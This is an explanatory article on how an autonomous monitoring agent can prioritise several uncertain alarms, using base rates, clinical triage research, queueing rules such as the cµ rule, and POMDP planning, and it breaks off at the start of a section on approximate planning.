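# How an autonomous agent should prioritise several uncertain alarms at once

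## What triage is and how it goes wrong

Triage means deciding quickly which of several cases to handle first, which can wait and which to drop. Nurses do it in emergency departments, and rescue crews at disasters. A computer program that monitors a ward, a network or a building has the same problem whenever it receives more alarms than it has time to answer. An alarm is a signal that harm may be under way or coming, and it may be false.

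Suppose an autonomous agent (a program that acts without waiting for instructions) manages a small hospital's equipment and receives three alarms at once. Alarm A indicates that the server that supports the infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, may be failing. Alarm B indicates a suspicious login to the patient records, and Alarm C indicates a fault in the cooling system.

| Alarm | Chance that it is real | Harm per minute if real | Minutes to handle |
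|---|---|---|---|
| A: infusion-pump server | 10% | 50 units | 10 |
| B: suspicious login | 40% | 10 units | 5 |
| C: cooling fault | 90% | 2 units | 2 |

The agent can handle only one alarm at a time, and a false alarm takes as long to handle as a real one. A real danger keeps doing harm until the agent deals with it.

An agent that sorts by likelihood handles the alarms in the order C, B, A, and sorting by severity reverses that order. The cooling fault (C) is almost certainly real, so starting there is unlikely to waste effort, while starting with the server (A) means the worst possibility never has to wait. But sorting by likelihood ignores harm, sorting by severity ignores probability, and both ignore handling time. Starting with A delays the other two alarms by ten minutes, and nine times out of ten nothing is wrong with the server. Starting with C delays A by only two minutes. Queueing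 theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can settle the order for these numbers.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

The probabilities in the table are easy to get badly wrong, because even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

A false alarm (a false positive) is an alarm with no danger behind it. A miss (a false negative) is a real danger treated as harmless, either because no alarm sounded or because someone closed the alarm without looking into it. Engineers and doctors usually describe a detector by its sensitivity, the share of real dangers that set it off, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases in which it does not go off. An agent facing an alarm needs to know how likely that alarm is to be real. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all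 cases in which the danger is present.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of faults, also fires on 5% of healthy cases, and watches machines of which 1% are faulty. Run it on 10,000 machines. A hundred have a fault, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 are healthy, but 5% of 9,900 is 495. The agent therefore receives 590 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 16%. As a formula:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

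With these numbers, the share of alarms that are right is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. The same detector would be right in 68% of its alarms if one machine in ten were faulty, and in fewer than 2% if one in a thousand were.

Reducing false alarms would improve the predictive value much more than detecting more faults would. Cutting false alarms from 5% of healthy machines to 1% would raise it from 16% to 49%, while raising sensitivity to 100% would bring it only to 17%. The absence of an alarm is already very informative, since only five of the 9,410 machines that set off no alarm have a fault.

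The 10% for alarm A is a predictive value of this kind. The detector just described would produce it if about six servers in a thousand were failing, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that the sensor is poor. Counting correct answers is also a bad way to judge an agent here, because an agent that dismissed every alarm like A (closed it without further review) would be right nine times in ten but miss every server failure the detector had caught.

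### Ranking cases against each other

Triage depends on who else is waiting, whereas a doctor can diagnose one patient without considering the others. The suspicious login might come first on a quiet night and last on a busy one, even though it has the same 40% chance of being real both times.

Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, set three conditions for calling something triage. Resources must be at least modestly scarce; someone must assess each patient's needs, usually in a brief examination; and that person must follow an established plan. Triage is unnecessary when there are enough resources to treat everyone without delay, and pointless when there are none. For an agent, the plan is a triage policy, a rule for choosing what to do next. Unlike a classifier, which labels one case at a time, the policy has to take into account all the waiting alarms and what the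 agent knows about each.

Military surgeons took about a century to describe this competition for time. Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's Imperial Guard, wrote in his memoirs of the 1812 Russian campaign that the dangerously wounded should come first, whatever their rank. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed that surgeons concentrate on patients who need immediate treatment and are likely to benefit from it, and defer both slight wounds and probably fatal ones. A surgical manual from the First World War added that when more than a thousand cases suddenly reached a hospital of 300 or 400 beds, an urgent case that would take a long time might have to wait, because surgeons could use that time to treat "a dozen others, almost equally exigent".

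Larrey's rule sorts by the harm column of the table, and the manual adds the handling times. None of the three rules makes much use of the probability column, presumably because a surgeon can see that a wound is real, even if not always how bad it is. An agent reading alarms can't see whether the problems they report are real.

Somebody also has to choose the units of harm in triage. Some planners in the First World War wanted to treat the lightly wounded first, because they could soon return to combat. Iserson and Moskop recount that when the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, American military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could go back to duty, rather than to soldiers with infected wounds. The ranking was sensible given the aim of returning soldiers to duty, and most of the controversy is about that aim.

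Because cases compete, a mistake about one can harm another. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation of the Expected Time Course of Patients With Trauma* (2023) describes how this happens in disasters, where immediate care for people who are not critically injured quickly uses up resources and may delay treatment for others. Cases would still compete if the agent had perfect knowledge. If it knew that all three hospital alarms were real, it would still have seventeen minutes of work to do and would have to choose an order.

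Simultaneity and ambiguity make triage difficult in different ways. If several alarms are all certainly real, the agent has to schedule its responses. If a single alarm is doubtful and nothing else is waiting, the agent can take time to check it before acting, and the delay affects only that alarm. But when several doubtful alarms arrive at once, checking the server also delays the response to the login and the cooling fault.

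Disaster medicine deals with this by triaging in rounds. *Utstein-Style Template for Uniform Data Reporting of Acute Medical Response in Disasters* (2012) describes a quick first sweep of all the victims, followed by repeated reassessments that grow more thorough as the gap between needs and resources narrows. On this view, speed is part of how well triage performs, because a rough ranking made at once may be more useful than an accurate one made late.

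Alarms that arrive together may also have a common cause. The hospital example treats the three alarms as unrelated to keep the arithmetic simple, but in practice a cooling fault could overheat a server. An agent that had confirmed C would then have reason to think A is more than 10% likely.

### Where the evidence comes from

Four bodies of knowledge bear on the agent's problem, and they developed largely separately. Clinical triage began on Larrey's battlefields and reached civilian hospitals late. The first systematic description of its use in emergency departments appeared only in 1964. Alarm research has roots in the Second World War, when psychologists studied why radar operators missed rare signals on their screens. Incident command, a system for organising several agencies in one emergency, was developed after 17 major fires burned half a million acres of southern California in thirteen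 days in 1970. Chase (1980) recounts in *FIRESCOPE* that fire services found it difficult and sometimes impossible to set rational priorities for scarce resources during those fires. The part of planning theory that deals with hidden situations goes back to Åström (1965), whose *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* is an early treatment of the model now known as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

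### Undertriage, overtriage and what to divide by

Most of the measurements come from clinical triage, where undertriage means giving a case less urgency than it needs and overtriage means giving it more. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* that undertriage can let a patient's condition worsen, while overtriage uses up scarce resources and can expose the patient to needless and possibly harmful tests or treatment.

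These definitions don't specify the denominator, and the choice of denominator can change a result tenfold. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria*, Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019) followed injured patients at five hospitals that could call out a full trauma team, a limited one or none. They counted a patient as severely injured if the Injury Severity Score, a scale that runs up to 75, was above 15. Under the old criteria for calling the team, their counts give the following results.

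| | Severe injury | Minor or no injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team called | 43 | 107 | 150 |
| Full team not called | 50 | 987 | 1,037 |
| Total | 93 | 1,094 | 1,187 |

Nobody called the full team for 1,037 patients, 50 of whom were severely injured, so 4.8% of the decisions not to call it were mistakes. Those 50 were also 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. This second figure, which is one minus the sensitivity, is the chance that a severely injured person went without the full team, and it is the one a patient would care about. Trauma researchers often report the first figure, calculated by what they call the matrix method. It looks reassuring here mainly because the denominator includes 987 people with minor injuries.

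The overtriage rate also depends on the denominator. The 107 patients who got a full team without needing one are 71.3% of all full-team calls, but only 9.8% of the patients without severe injuries. Trauma centres tend to prefer the first measure because the second depends on how many patients with minor injuries are counted. The hospital in *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol in a Norwegian trauma centre* (2012) treated about 3,400 people a year who had only minor injuries. Hardly anyone would have considered a trauma team for them, and including them in the second measure would have made overtriage look negligible.

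The two measures of undertriage can move in opposite directions. When the Swedish hospitals adopted new criteria, undertriage by the matrix method rose from 4.8% to 7.1%, while the share of severely injured patients who went without the full team fell from 53.8% to 49.4%. Neither change was statistically significant. A smaller denominator is enough to explain the rise in the matrix figure, without any extra mistakes. The new criteria cut the number of limited alerts from 988 to 531, and nearly all of the reduction was among people without severe injuries, who were then no longer counted in the denominator.

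The gap between the two figures depends on the base rate. *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* (Holmberg, Mani and colleagues, 2022) reports 47 undertriaged patients in a later Swedish cohort. They made up 11.2% of the patients without a full alert and 28.8% of the severely injured. About a quarter of the patients in that cohort had severe injuries, against 8% in the earlier one, so minor cases lowered the first figure less.

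Researchers sometimes compare the same undertriage benchmark with different measures. The American College of Surgeons suggests keeping undertriage to about 5%. Linder and colleagues compare this figure with their matrix result. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit of the Swedish On Scene Injury Severity Prediction* (Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the share of severely injured patients who went to a hospital other than a trauma centre, which was 56.0% in its Norwegian data. A hospital could be well within the 5% limit on the first measure but exceed it tenfold on the second.

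Even with an agreed denominator, researchers would still have to decide which cases were really urgent. *Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage in an Adult Trauma Population* (Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that mass-casualty triage has no accepted standard for this. The study applied SALT, an American triage method, to the records of 3,097 trauma patients and measured what share of the patients who belonged in the "delayed" category SALT had placed there. The share was 1.3% when a score built from breathing, blood pressure and consciousness determined who belonged in the category, and 72.2% when a set of expert criteria based on clinical findings and diagnoses was used instead.

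Research on AI triage has the same difficulty. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, pooled three studies covering 1,303 cases and estimated that 5.0% of cases were undertriaged, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 92%. The studies differed in their settings, urgency categories and definitions of safe triage. When the reviewers recalculated the errors using a single distinction, between patients who needed a professional and patients who could look after themselves, the estimate rose only slightly, to 5.9%, but the interval narrowed to between 0.8% and 32.6%.

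## Queueing theory: which alarm first, and when to check

The agent in the hospital example has 17 minutes of work to do and can choose only the order. Each minute an alarm waits, the expected harm is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the harm per minute if it is. That is 10% of 50, or 5 units, for the infusion-pump server (A), 4 units for the suspicious login (B) and 1.8 units for the cooling fault (C).

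### The cµ rule

Take any order the agent might follow and look at two neighbouring alarms in it. The first costs c₁ per minute of waiting and takes t₁ minutes to handle, and the second costs c₂ and takes t₂. If the agent swaps them, it finishes the second alarm t₁ minutes sooner, which saves c₂ × t₁, and finishes the first t₂ minutes later, which costs c₁ × t₂. No other alarm finishes sooner or later, because the pair takes t₁ + t₂ minutes either way. So the swap pays if c₂ × t₁ is larger than c₁ × t₂, which is the same as

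c₂ ÷ t₂ > c₁ ÷ t₁

If the alarms are not in order from highest c ÷ t to lowest, some neighbouring pair is the wrong way round, and swapping that pair lowers the total. The order with the lowest total therefore runs from highest c ÷ t to lowest. Queueing theorists write µ for the service rate, 1 ÷ t, and call this the cµ rule. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2017), in *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions*, trace it to a 1956 paper by Smith and list later proofs that it is optimal in various other settings. The rule ranks alarms but gives no threshold for leaving one unchecked.

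| Alarm | Expected harm per minute (c) | Minutes to handle (t) | Index (c ÷ t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: infusion-pump server | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B: suspicious login | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| C: cooling fault | 1.8 | 2 | 0.9 |

The agent should handle C, then B, then A. The expected harm of an order is the sum of each alarm's expected harm per minute multiplied by the minute at which the agent finishes it.

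| Order | First alarm | Second alarm | Third alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 | 4 × 7 = 28 | 5 × 17 = 85 | 116.6 |
| A, B, C | 5 × 10 = 50 | 4 × 15 = 60 | 1.8 × 17 = 30.6 | 140.6 |

Three swaps turn the second order into the first. Moving B ahead of A saves 15 units (4 × 10 − 5 × 5), moving C ahead of A saves 8, and moving C ahead of B saves 1. Sorting by severity gives A, B, C, the worst of the six possible orders.

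Sorting by likelihood happens to give the right order here. If the server took 5 minutes to fix instead of 10, its index would be 1.0 and it would go first, despite being the alarm least likely to be real.

### When a check pays

Suppose the agent can also check alarm A, by spending k minutes on a test that shows for certain whether the server is failing. If it is failing, the harm rate is a known 50 instead of an expected 5, the index jumps to 5, and the best order becomes A, C, B. If the server is healthy, the agent drops A and handles C and B. Leaving out the k minutes for now, the costs are:

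- server failing (10%): 50 × 10 + 1.8 × 12 + 4 × 17 = 589.6
- server healthy (90%): 1.8 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 31.6
- average: 0.1 × 589.6 + 0.9 × 31.6 = 87.4

The check delays everything by k minutes, and each minute adds 5 + 4 + 1.8 = 10.8 units. The total is 87.4 + 10.8k units if the agent checks first and 116.6 if it doesn't check at all. Checking is worthwhile if k is less than 29.2 ÷ 10.8, or about 2.7 minutes.

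The check saves an average of 29.2 units, all from the one case in ten in which the server is failing. In that case, the agent fixes the server at minute 10 instead of minute 17, which saves 350 units, but finishes the other two alarms ten minutes later, which loses 58. The net saving is 292 units, and a tenth of that is 29.2. When the server is healthy, the check spares the agent a ten-minute trip, but this saves nothing because A was last in line and the trip would not have delayed another alarm.

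By the same calculation, checking B instead is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.8 minutes, and checking C only if it takes less than ten seconds. C is so likely to be real and so quick to fix that the agent may as well fix it without checking. Putting off the check on A doesn't help either, because if the agent deals with C first, the check on A has to take less than 2.3 minutes to be worth making.

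### Many unexamined cases

With twenty unexamined cases, the agent has to decide after every check whether to make another. Sun and colleagues solved a version of this problem for a single medic with N casualties, all present at the start, with no later arrivals. Each casualty is either "immediate" (probability α₁) or "delayed" (probability α₂), and the medic can tell which only by making a check that takes u minutes on average. Each minute of waiting adds a penalty of r₁ for an immediate patient, r₂ for a delayed one and r₀ for one the medic has not examined. The corresponding average treatment times are τ₁, τ₂ and τ₀. Sun and colleagues also assume that checking would waste time if there were only one patient.

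Under the best policy, the medic treats an immediate patient as soon as a check finds one, and sets delayed patients aside until nobody else is left. (This holds if an unexamined patient has a higher cµ index than a delayed one; otherwise the medic should never check.) The harder decision is whether to check the next unexamined patient or simply treat them. If i patients are unexamined, the medic should check one when the number set aside is below

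L(i) = [r₀(ũ − u) × i − (r₀ũ − c̃)] ÷ [r₂(u − τ̃)]

and otherwise treat one without checking. Here ũ = α₁(r₁τ₀ − r₀τ₁) ÷ r₀. The other two terms, τ̃ and c̃, are the average savings in treatment time and in cost during treatment that come from knowing a patient's class. Both are zero if knowing the class doesn't change the treatment. Plotted against i, L is a straight line, which the researchers call a switching curve.

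In the paper's worked example, immediate patients take 2 units of time to treat and incur a penalty of 10 for each unit they wait, while delayed patients take 4 and incur 2. A check takes 0.5. The numbers imply that 80% of patients are immediate, although the figure's caption gives 20%. Using 80% gives ũ ≈ 0.69 and L(i) = 1.56i − 5.76. L(i) is negative for three patients, so the medic should treat all three without checking. It is positive for four, so checking one is worthwhile. With ten patients unexamined, the medic should keep checking unless ten or more are already set aside; with five unexamined, the limit is three.

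When a check reveals a delayed patient, the medic can set that patient aside, and every other unexamined patient moves up by one treatment. The gain from a check therefore grows with the number of unexamined patients, even though a medic with too many patients might seem to have no time to sort them. Patients already set aside only lose from further checks, so having more of them weakens the case for checking.

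Whether to check also depends on how long a check takes. With ten patients and the same costs, the medic should check nobody if a check takes more than about 0.62 units (about 26% of the average treatment time), and everyone except the last patient if it takes less than about 0.18 units (about 7%). The medic needs the switching curve only for check times between these limits.

Sun and colleagues then tested the policy under harsher conditions, in which patients could die while waiting and their chances of survival did not fall at a constant rate. They modelled a lone paramedic on a battlefield with 5 to 25 casualties, 30-second checks, and treatments of four to eight minutes. An emergency physician with army experience estimated these times because he knew of no studies that had measured them. Using the switching curve raised mortality by at most 7.2% over the best possible policy. Never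 checking raised it by up to 9.3%, and checking everyone by up to 23.1%. In the worst cases, then, checking everyone did much more harm than never checking, which was only slightly worse than using the switching curve.

The advice to check when many are waiting also has a limit. Treating 25 casualties at eight minutes each takes more than three hours. Over that time, the two classes' chances of survival fall at similar average rates, so the order of treatment matters much less, and the policy based on the switching curve made no checks.

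### When alarms keep arriving

Alarms on a ward or a network keep coming, and checks are sometimes wrong. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) adds both complications to the same three researchers' earlier work. It models one server, random arrivals and two types of customer, with a check that can misclassify either type.

They give a simple test for ruling out checks altogether. Let q₁ be the share of customers that the check labels urgent. Under their assumptions, checking never pays if

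u + q₁τ₁ > τ₀

The left side is the average time the server spends on a customer before moving on to the next unexamined one. It includes the check and, if the label is urgent, the treatment. If this average is longer than treating the customer straight away would take, the check doesn't even help the customers behind.

Replacing α₁ with q₁ in the earlier formula for ũ gives a stricter limit on checking time. Suppose that every case takes ten minutes to handle, that 30% are urgent, and that keeping an urgent case waiting is ten times as bad as keeping a non-urgent one waiting. A perfect check can then be worthwhile only if it takes less than 5.1 minutes. The limit falls to 4.1 minutes if the check labels 90% of each type correctly, and to 2.0 minutes if it labels 70% correctly. For a check no better than a coin toss, the limit is zero.

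Sun and colleagues also compared checking everyone with checking no one, and found that checking everyone is better only in moderate traffic. In light traffic there is rarely a queue to reorder. In heavy traffic the checks use up capacity needed for the jobs themselves. An agent that handles an alarm in ten minutes can deal with six an hour, but only five if it first spends two minutes checking each one. If five and a half arrive every hour, checking them all makes the queue grow without limit.

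A lone medic can afford to check a large crowd because nobody else is coming, so the delay falls on a fixed number of people. With continuing arrivals, every check also delays people who have not arrived yet. But a busy server does not have to choose between all and none. Where checks are worthwhile at all, the best policy again depends on how many customers are unexamined and how many the server has set aside, and this flexibility is worth more as traffic rises. Across 1,200 computed scenarios, the better of the two fixed policies cost at most 7.3% more than the optimal one when the load was 30%, and up to 38.4% more when it was 90%. (Load here means the share of the server's time that checking and treating everyone would take.)

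### Imperfect signals and repeated tests

Most alarm systems give the agent a rough score for each alarm before it checks anything. Sorting these scores into a few bands, such as high, medium and low, discards useful information, as Argon and Ziya (2009) show in *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*. In their model, each customer arrives with a signal equal to the probability of belonging to the more important type. If waiting costs rise linearly with time, adding priority classes lowers the total cost, and serving the customer with the highest signal first beats any policy with a finite number of classes.

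This result covers two types of customer, so it doesn't justify ranking by probability when alarms differ in harm and handling time, as the three hospital alarms do. For those alarms the agent would rank by the full index, and the lesson is not to round it. The result also depends on costs rising in a straight line with waiting time. In a simulation with quadratic costs, where each further minute of waiting does more harm than the last, serving the highest signal first did poorly and a policy with just two classes did well. This is probably because customers with low signals can wait a very long time under a strict ranking, and quadratic costs weight long waits very heavily.

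An agent may be able to run several inconclusive tests on the same alarm. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) study when a server should stop testing a customer and decide the customer's type. The server should keep testing while its estimated probability that the customer is of a given type stays within an interval, and decide once the probability leaves it. The interval narrows as the queue grows, so an agent with more alarms waiting should decide with less certainty.

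The base rate affects the search strategy only when there is a queue. The interval then gets narrower when the two types are harder to tell apart in advance, presumably because the next customers will also take a long time to diagnose. Alizamir and colleagues also find that under congestion the server should sometimes settle on one type even though the test results point to the other.

People seem to adjust too little to the length of the queue. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) tested a model of this kind in a laboratory. Participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and more testing would have caused little delay, and too late when the queue was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the optimal policy. An agent that learned triage by imitating human decisions might pick up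 the same habit.

How long an alarm takes to handle can be as uncertain as how dangerous it is. In *Scheduling with Testing*, Levi, Magnanti and Shaposhnik (2019) study a server that can either process jobs or first test them to learn attributes such as their urgency and processing time. With several classes of job, the best policy is again a threshold rule. A sequel, *Scheduling with Testing of Heterogeneous Jobs*, allows every job to be different, which is closer to a real list of alarms. The exact optimum is then much harder to find, but in numerical experiments two simple policies were within 0.1% of it on average, though in rare cases they were as much as 10% away. One of them is a version of Smith's rule that adapts as test results come in. If the inputs are right, an agent therefore probably gives up little by using a simple index instead of searching for the perfect schedule.

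### When the cost of waiting changes

The cµ rule assumes that the tenth minute of waiting does as much harm as the first. That assumption fails when, for example, an intruder is copying records faster and faster. The usual fix is the generalised cµ rule, which replaces c with the harm done by waiting one more minute, so an alarm with accelerating harm moves up the list as it waits. Sun and colleagues credit Van Mieghem (1995) with showing that this rule is asymptotically optimal (roughly, in the limit of a very busy queue) when the harm from each further minute keeps rising.

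A rule based only on the current harm from waiting does even worse when there are deadlines. Suppose the infusion pumps have a backup that lasts 12 minutes. A failing server then does no harm before minute 12, but causes 1,000 units of harm at once if the agent has not fixed it by then. The rule therefore puts the server alarm, A, last, and the order C, B, A has an expected harm of 3.6 + 28 + 100 = 131.6 units. The order C, A, B reduces this to 3.6 + 0 + 68 = 71.6, because the agent starts on the server at minute 2, the latest it can start and still finish in time. The agent has to look ahead to the deadline to find this order.

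Casualties lie somewhere between these cases. *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents* (Mills, 2012) models the order in which ambulances should take patients to hospital when each patient's chance of survival falls along a curve. If one group's chance falls faster than another's throughout the operation, that group should go first, even if its members are less likely to survive at any given time.

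Immediate patients' chances of survival usually fall quickly at first, then more slowly once little chance remains. Delayed patients' chances hold steady for a while, then start to fall faster than those of immediate patients. START, which was the most widely used mass-casualty protocol in the United States, nevertheless sends every immediate patient before any delayed one. Under the best policy in Mills's model, ambulances take immediate patients up to a certain time, then all the delayed patients, and finally any remaining immediate patients.

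Mills's rule of thumb is to switch to delayed patients at the time they begin to decline faster than the others, minus half the time needed to transport all the delayed patients. In one scenario, they begin to decline faster after 35 minutes. With 20 delayed patients and 30-minute round trips, 15 ambulances would need 40 minutes to move them, so the switch comes at minute 15. With ten ambulances, it comes at minute 5. With five, the result is negative, so delayed patients should go first from the beginning.

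In simulations with 50 casualties and five ambulances, this rule lowered mortality among critical patients by an average of 0.7% to 6.8% compared with START, depending on the scenario. With 15 ambulances, the average gain never exceeded 1.2%. The survival curves rest partly on expert opinion, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the rule's advantage over START seems fairly robust. When Mills randomly changed the curves' parameters by up to 10%, the unchanged rule did significantly worse than START in only 2 of 7,500 simulated cases.

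### Wrong probabilities and linked alarms

All these rules take the probabilities and harm rates as given, but in practice the agent has to estimate them. Alarm A would move from last place to first if its chance of being real were above 18% instead of 10%. With the detector described earlier, this would happen if about twelve servers in a thousand were failing instead of six, and few hospitals could tell which of those rates applied to them.

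A mistake near the tipping point adds little expected harm. If A's true chance is twelve in a thousand and the agent still handles it last, expected harm is about 4% higher than it needs to be. If the true chance were 40%, the same mistake would raise expected harm by 28%. Sun and colleagues found similar tolerance when the true share of immediate patients differed by up to 30% from the share the medic had assumed, with the switching-curve policy staying within 7% of the optimal mortality rate on average. The agent therefore needs good estimates mainly for alarms whose harm is so large that a modest error in probability would move them far up the list.

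The calculations also assume that the alarms are unrelated. This assumption doesn't affect the result if the agent fixes its order in advance and handling one alarm doesn't prevent another, because the expected total loss is the sum of the separate expected losses whether or not the dangers tend to occur together. The assumption matters when the agent can change its plan as it learns more. In the hospital example, though, confirming the cooling fault changes little. The fault was already 90% likely, so confirming it can raise A's probability to 11% at most, which is not enough to move the server ahead of the login.

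## Planning when the true situation is hidden

The cµ rule gives each alarm its own probability and its own place in the order, which doesn't work when two alarms may have the same cause. The rule also can't be used to compare handling an alarm now with waiting a minute for a clearer reading. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) addresses both problems. It models step-by-step decisions by an agent that can't see the true situation, and it uses a single set of probabilities for everything that may be wrong.

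### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a standard definition. They write it with rewards, and costs are the same thing with the sign reversed. For the hospital agent, the parts are:

| Part | Meaning for the hospital agent |
|---|---|
| States, s | Every combination of what may be wrong, such as "server failing, login harmless, cooling faulty" |
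| Actions, a | Repair something, check an alarm, or wait |
| Observations, o | Alarms, silences and test results |
| Transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′) | The chance that state s becomes s′ after action a, for example because a repair works or a new fault appears |
| Observation probabilities, O(s′, a, o) | The chance of observing o after action a if the state is now s′, which depends on how good the sensors are |
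| Costs, C(s, a) | The harm done during the step, plus the cost of the action |
| Discount, γ | A number up to 1 that gives later costs less weight |

The discount keeps the total finite when alarms never stop coming, but it also gives less weight to slow dangers. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, harm an hour away counts 55% as much as the same harm now.

The agent never sees the state. Instead it keeps a belief, which is a probability b(s) for every state s. After taking action a and observing o, it calculates a new belief b′:

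b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by Pr(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a correctly calculated belief contains all the useful information from the agent's past. The agent can therefore discard its log of old alarms and choose each action using only the current belief.

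### Two alarms with one cause

Suppose that a power fault has a prior probability of 5%. Each of two alarms goes off with probability 0.9 if the fault is present and 0.1 if it isn't. Nothing changes between the two readings, so the update only has to weigh the evidence:

- after one alarm: 0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%
- after two alarms: 0.05 × 0.9² ÷ (0.05 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.1²) = 81%

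Squaring the probabilities is right only if the two alarms make their mistakes independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, the second always goes off with the first, so hearing it leaves the belief at 32%. If the second alarm has its own sensor and stays silent, that silence is also evidence, and it lowers the belief to exactly 5% again.

The agent may not know whether the alarms share a sensor. If it starts by giving a shared sensor a 50% chance, hearing both alarms raises its belief in a power fault to 45%. That is much closer to the 32% it would reach if it knew the sensor was shared than to the 81% it would reach if it knew the alarms were independent. Alarms that share a sensor go off together more often, so hearing both raises the chance of a shared sensor from 50% to 74%.

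These differences can change the order of work. Suppose the power fault does 10 units of harm a minute and takes ten minutes to repair. If the alarms share a sensor, its cµ index is 0.32, which puts it behind all three of the earlier hospital alarms. If the sensors are independent, the index is 0.81, and the fault moves up to second, just ahead of the suspicious login. An agent that scored the two power alarms separately would give each a 32% probability in both cases. It would also count two repair jobs, although one repair deals with both alarms. The agent therefore sometimes has to rank possible causes instead of individual alarms.

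### Acting, checking and waiting in one calculation

Let V(b) be the expected cost of starting from belief b and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = min over a of [C(b, a) + γ × Σₒ Pr(o) × V(b′)]

For each action, the agent adds the expected immediate loss to the average future loss across the beliefs it might reach, then takes the action with the lowest total. The same equation applies to checks, which change only the agent's belief; repairs, which mainly change the world; and waiting, which can change both.

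After the first power alarm, the agent's belief that the fault is real is 32%. Suppose switching to backup power causes a loss of 40 units through disruption, while ignoring a real fault causes a loss of 100. Dismissing the alarm has an expected loss of 32.1 units, so it is better than switching. But suppose the second alarm has its own sensor and is about to take a reading. There is a 36% chance that it will go off, which would raise the belief to 81% and make switching worthwhile. Otherwise the belief falls to 5% and the agent should dismiss the first alarm. Waiting for the reading therefore has an expected loss of 0.357 × 40 + 0.643 × 5 = 17.5 units, plus any harm from the delay.

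The saving of 14.6 units is the value of information, which is how much an observation lowers the expected cost of the agent's best decision, before counting the cost of getting it. If each minute of delay adds 10 units of harm when the fault is real, waiting adds an average of 3.2 units a minute, so the agent should wait for the reading if it will come within about four and a half minutes. If the two alarms shared a sensor, the reading would be worth nothing, because the agent would dismiss the alarm either way.

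Kaelbling and colleagues use a simple game to show how many checks an agent should make. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other door earns 10, and listening loses 1 but gives the right answer 85% of the time. In the long run, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97% sure where the tiger is. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. The agent can follow either rule just by keeping a count, so a long calculation beforehand can produce a simple policy.

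### Why exact plans are out of reach

Real alarm systems are far larger than the tiger game. If each of 20 alarms may be real or false, there are about a million states, and the belief is a list of a million probabilities. The number of possible histories grows even faster. With five actions and three alarms that can each be on or off, it multiplies by 40 every minute and reaches about ten quadrillion after ten minutes. Researchers call these two problems the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history. The exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues presented in 1998 became impractical beyond about 15 states, which is fewer than the 16 that four yes-or-no faults produce.

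Faster computers won't remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, it is as hard as any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and probably harder than NP-complete problems. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely can't carry out the best policy efficiently. The textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* notes that no algorithm can solve every case when there is no fixed end point.

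According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a nearly optimal policy in general, unless some widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

All these results concern the hardest cases, and good sensors can make planning easier. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, study problems in which a single observation is enough to guess the state correctly with at least some fixed probability ρ, whatever the state is. Their algorithm for these problems comes as close to the optimum as the user wants, with a running time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

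The algorithm works because a compact summary can replace the agent's full history. If the agent knew that a recent guess had been right, it could work out its belief from the events since then. The chance that at least one guess was right reaches 99% after seven readings if ρ is one half, and after 44 if ρ is one tenth. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, so the algorithm keeps a probability for each possibility. Older events can still affect these probabilities, but the algorithm doesn't need to store the whole history because it can update the probabilities at each step.

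A fixed ρ is hard to maintain when many things may go wrong at once. If 20 machines each have a sensor that is right 90% of the time, and the sensors err independently, one set of readings gives the correct state of all 20 machines only 12% of the time. The theory is therefore more encouraging for a system with a few well-instrumented parts than for a large one in an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short time than the people on duty can deal with.

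### Approximate planning

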